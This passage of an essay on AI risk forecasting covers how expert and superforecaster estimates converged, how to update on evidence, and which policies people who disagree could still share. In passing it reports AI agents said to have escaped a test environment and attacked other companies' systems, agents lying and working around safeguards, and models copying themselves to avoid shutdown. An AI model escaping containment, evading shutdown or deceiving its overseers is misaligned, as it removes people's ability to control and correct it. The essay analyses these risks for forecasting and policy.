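These results favour the pessimists on some questions but not all. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI's effects arrive later than its abilities. But superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July, so customers were adopting AI faster than expected too.

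Many forecasters were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking people for ranges they were 90 percent confident contained the right answer. On a question about competitive programming, their ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could be right.

### Have the two sides converged?

Events have settled the disagreement about AI's abilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May 2026. One question, repeated from the summer of 2025, asked how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture.

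| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected level in 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| The same, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if they do | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year when AI will succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Share who expect AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% |

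The survey defined AGI as AI that can outperform a professional in the top 10 percent on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than experts did, but by 2026 they expected it to reach both milestones slightly sooner.

Some of this convergence may be copying. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2024 that once a forecasting exercise publishes its medians, later forecasters may start from them and adjust only slightly. The superforecasters' new average of 7.89 is suspiciously close to the experts' old average of 7.86. But the experts' average also rose, which copying the superforecasters wouldn't explain. A year of surprising progress probably raised both averages.

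It is harder to tell whether estimates of catastrophe have converged. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, while the institute's 2026 panel of experts gave 5 percent for a broadly similar event. The lower figure may reflect who was asked, because the two groups were different and the tournament had attracted specialists in threats to humanity. The best test would be to ask the 2022 participants the same questions again.

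Well-known individuals show no sign of agreeing. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute still described forecasts of catastrophic risk as varying "wildly". The superforecasters on its panel now expect AGI as soon as the experts do, but they are more likely than the experts to expect AI to do good. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration showed the same pattern.

### How the cruxes stand

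The most promising crux from 2023 was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect them more than theory did. The concerned group would have taken some comfort from several more years of progress without such demonstrations.

*We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists the incidents of that summer. In July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken out of a secure test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In September Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. Escaping from a test meets only part of the condition in the METR question, which also requires the agents to keep themselves running while people try to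 stop them. Even so, the median sceptic's 1 percent chance of a "yes" now looks low.

Events have settled some older disputes. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, recalls that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet, or let them run without a human approving each step. Companies now do all three. Cotra adds that there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to finish a task. An optimist can no longer argue that people will be too careful to deploy agents this way, but could still believe that people will stay in control.

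### When the same event moves both sides

Suppose pessimists predict that AI systems will increasingly resist human control, and optimists predict that they won't. An optimist gives the pessimists' prediction a 1 percent chance of being right, and a pessimist gives it 80 percent. Then something happens that both consider three times as likely if the pessimists are right. The tournament's AI results favoured the experts by roughly the same ratio.

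The optimist and the pessimist should each multiply their odds by three. The optimist's odds rise from 1 to 99 (1 percent) to 3 to 99 (2.9 percent), and the pessimist's rise from 4 to 1 (80 percent) to 12 to 1 (92 percent). The table shows what happens if more such events follow.

| Events so far | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80% | 79 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 92.3% | 89.4 |
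| 2 | 8.3% | 97.3% | 89.0 |
| 3 | 21.4% | 99.1% | 77.7 |
| 4 | 45.0% | 99.7% | 54.7 |
| 5 | 71.1% | 99.9% | 28.8 |

After one event, the optimist's credence in the pessimists' model has nearly tripled, but the gap between the optimist and the pessimist is wider than before. An observer who checked then might conclude that evidence was useless in this dispute. By the fifth event, the optimist thinks the model is probably right, and the gap is closing fast because the pessimist's credence is already so high that it can barely rise.

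The five events have to be independent. If five companies reported that models had escaped from their tests, but all had used the same faulty testing software, the reports would count as little more than one event. The optimist's estimate should then be closer to 3 percent than to 71 percent.

The two people also have to agree on how likely each event was under each model, and real disputes tend to get stuck here. An optimist might say that any capable agent told to finish a task will use whatever openings a badly sealed test leaves, whether or not AI is going to resist control. On that view, an escape is equally likely under both models and is evidence for neither. The pessimist could then keep multiplying the odds by three and reach 99.9 percent after five events, while the optimist uses a different number.

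| How likely the optimist thinks each event is on the pessimists' model, compared with the optimists' | Optimist after five events | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as likely | 71.1% | 28.8 |
| 1.5 times as likely | 7.1% | 92.8 |
| Equally likely | 1% | 98.9 |
| 0.8 times as likely | 0.3% | 99.6 |

In the last row, the optimist finds each escape slightly reassuring, perhaps because people caught it and fixed the problem. The optimist and the pessimist then see the same five events and end up almost as far apart as possible.

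People can guard against this by saying beforehand what an event would mean. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot of this kind, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI achieved certain hypothetical results. METR wanted to find where the forecasters disagreed most, since people already disputed what measurements of AI's research abilities implied.

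### Changes of mind you can see coming

People don't have to wait for evidence that they already expect. Suppose Dana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 4 percent. She also thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will be running whole software companies within three years, and she admits that if she saw this she would raise her estimate to 15 percent. Even if she would drop to zero otherwise, her estimate today should be at least

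0.6 × 15% = 9%.

Dana has to either raise her estimate now or decide that AI-run companies are less likely, or less worrying, than she thought.

The same rule limits pessimists. Erik is at 95 percent, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that researchers will soon find a reliable way to check an AI's goals, and that this would bring him down to 50. Even if he would be completely certain of catastrophe otherwise, his estimate today should be at most

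0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 100% = 90%.

People can still sometimes predict which way their estimates will move. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent might expect to rise to 11 if AI keeps improving for two years, which they consider 90 percent likely, and to fall to 1 if it stalls. Their average future estimate is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%, because the unlikely fall is large enough to offset the likely rise. They are therefore consistent even though they will probably become more worried.

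People also shouldn't adopt every reaction they expect to have later. Dana may expect a demonstration of powerful AI to frighten her without teaching her anything new. If so, she has to decide whether her judgment is better now or will be better when she is frightened. People who have used a technology usually understand it better than people who have only imagined it, so a fear she expects to feel later is often worth taking seriously, but vivid experiences can also mislead.

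Forecasters can apply the rule to their recent record. A single upward revision, like the superforecasters' rise from 7.50 to 7.89 on Silver's scale, isn't a sign of error. But if the superforecasters expect, on average, to revise upwards by about as much again next year, they should raise their forecast now. Todd put more weight on the faster trend by the end of 2025, and says the forecasts made after that were more accurate.

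### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments shouldn't act on these estimates at all. Insurers can justify a probability with data from thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by extrapolating from the many small ones that hit the Earth. AI catastrophe has no close precedents and no tested theory. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show that this judgement is reliable.

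In a thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell confidently from their Brier scores which forecaster was better, because the second forecaster's errors occur only on rare events and each one changes the score very little.

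The number is that large because it mixes the rare events with all the others. The problem would show up much sooner in the second forecaster's 1 percent predictions alone. If 300 of them were about practically impossible events, none would happen. If the 1 percent forecasts were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. So people can check whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general, but they can't collect 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and the objection still holds for the forecasts that matter here.

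AI forecasters don't remove the difficulty. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But cruxes are conditional questions, about how one event would change the chance of another, and Alexander says researchers still need to learn how much of this skill carries over to other kinds of question, including conditional ones.

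Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that because restricting AI would burden particular people and companies, fairness requires a government to give them reasons it can explain, and a forecaster's hunch isn't enough. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they show who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress, and because they work well alongside scenarios and other tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI milestones, so this part of the reply doesn't answer their main objection.

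Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of catastrophe. A reader identified this as a weaker point in their essay, because if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it.

Cotra is much more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor but has some sympathy for them. Science has strict rules about what counts as evidence, and Cotra expects that relaxing them for policy would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to sensible AI regulation. But strict rules also cause delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, about 80 years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

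AI may advance too quickly to allow that much time. Cotra's example is a METR experiment in which early 2025 AI tools seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat it with late 2025 tools, developers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI. Cotra still thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing on enough to support serious technical standards, since fast progress also gives them more to study.

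Irving expects the main disagreements to last until it is too late to change course, and thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. This worry is reasonable because, if one of the five events in the example happened every two years, the optimist would need ten years to reach 71 percent.

Years without a catastrophe wouldn't settle the dispute either. Suppose a pessimist sees a 25 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, including a 3 percent chance before 2030. If 2030 arrives safely, the pessimist should lower the estimate to 22 ÷ 97, or 22.7 percent. That drop may be smaller than an optimist expects, because the pessimist already thought a catastrophe before 2030 was unlikely.

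Irving is right that waiting for proof is itself a decision. Irving also recommends a pause, but that doesn't follow from the first point, because whether to pause depends on what would be lost by pausing and how much danger a pause would remove.

### What people can do while they disagree

Two people can support the same policy without agreeing about the risk, as long as the policy is worth its cost on both their estimates. To compare policies, suppose people measure the cost of each one by the extra chance of catastrophe they would accept to avoid it. A policy is then worthwhile if the risk is higher than

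cost ÷ share of the risk that the policy removes.

The figures in this table are invented.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits and incident reports | 0.005 points | 5% | 0.1% |
| A long pause in development | 2 points | 20% | 10% |

In 2023, the median sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant put it at 20 percent. At those probabilities, both would support the audits, but only the concerned participant would support the pause. They could therefore enact the audits while still arguing about the probability, which matters only for the pause.

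People may also disagree about the other columns. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably add to the danger, so they would not support a pause however high the estimate of the risk. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who criticised their essay added that such policies should also do good if the risk is high, which is fair but harder to achieve.

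Support for slowing AI development has spread well beyond people who expect disaster. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. According to Millar, Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, endorsed the call. It is easier to agree that everyone should slow down than to agree on who should go first, how long the slowdown should last, and who should check that companies comply.

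Optimists and pessimists could also agree now on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. Suppose they promise a pause if METR finds that a model can copy itself and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic thought this only 1 percent likely, so if a pause would lose 2 points, the promise would lose only 0.02 points in expectation. The concerned group thought it 25 percent likely and would consider the promise valuable. But if Irving is right about the timing, this sign could come too late, because a model that can already avoid being switched off might not be easy to pause. A safer trigger would be an earlier result, such as a model copying itself inside a sealed laboratory.
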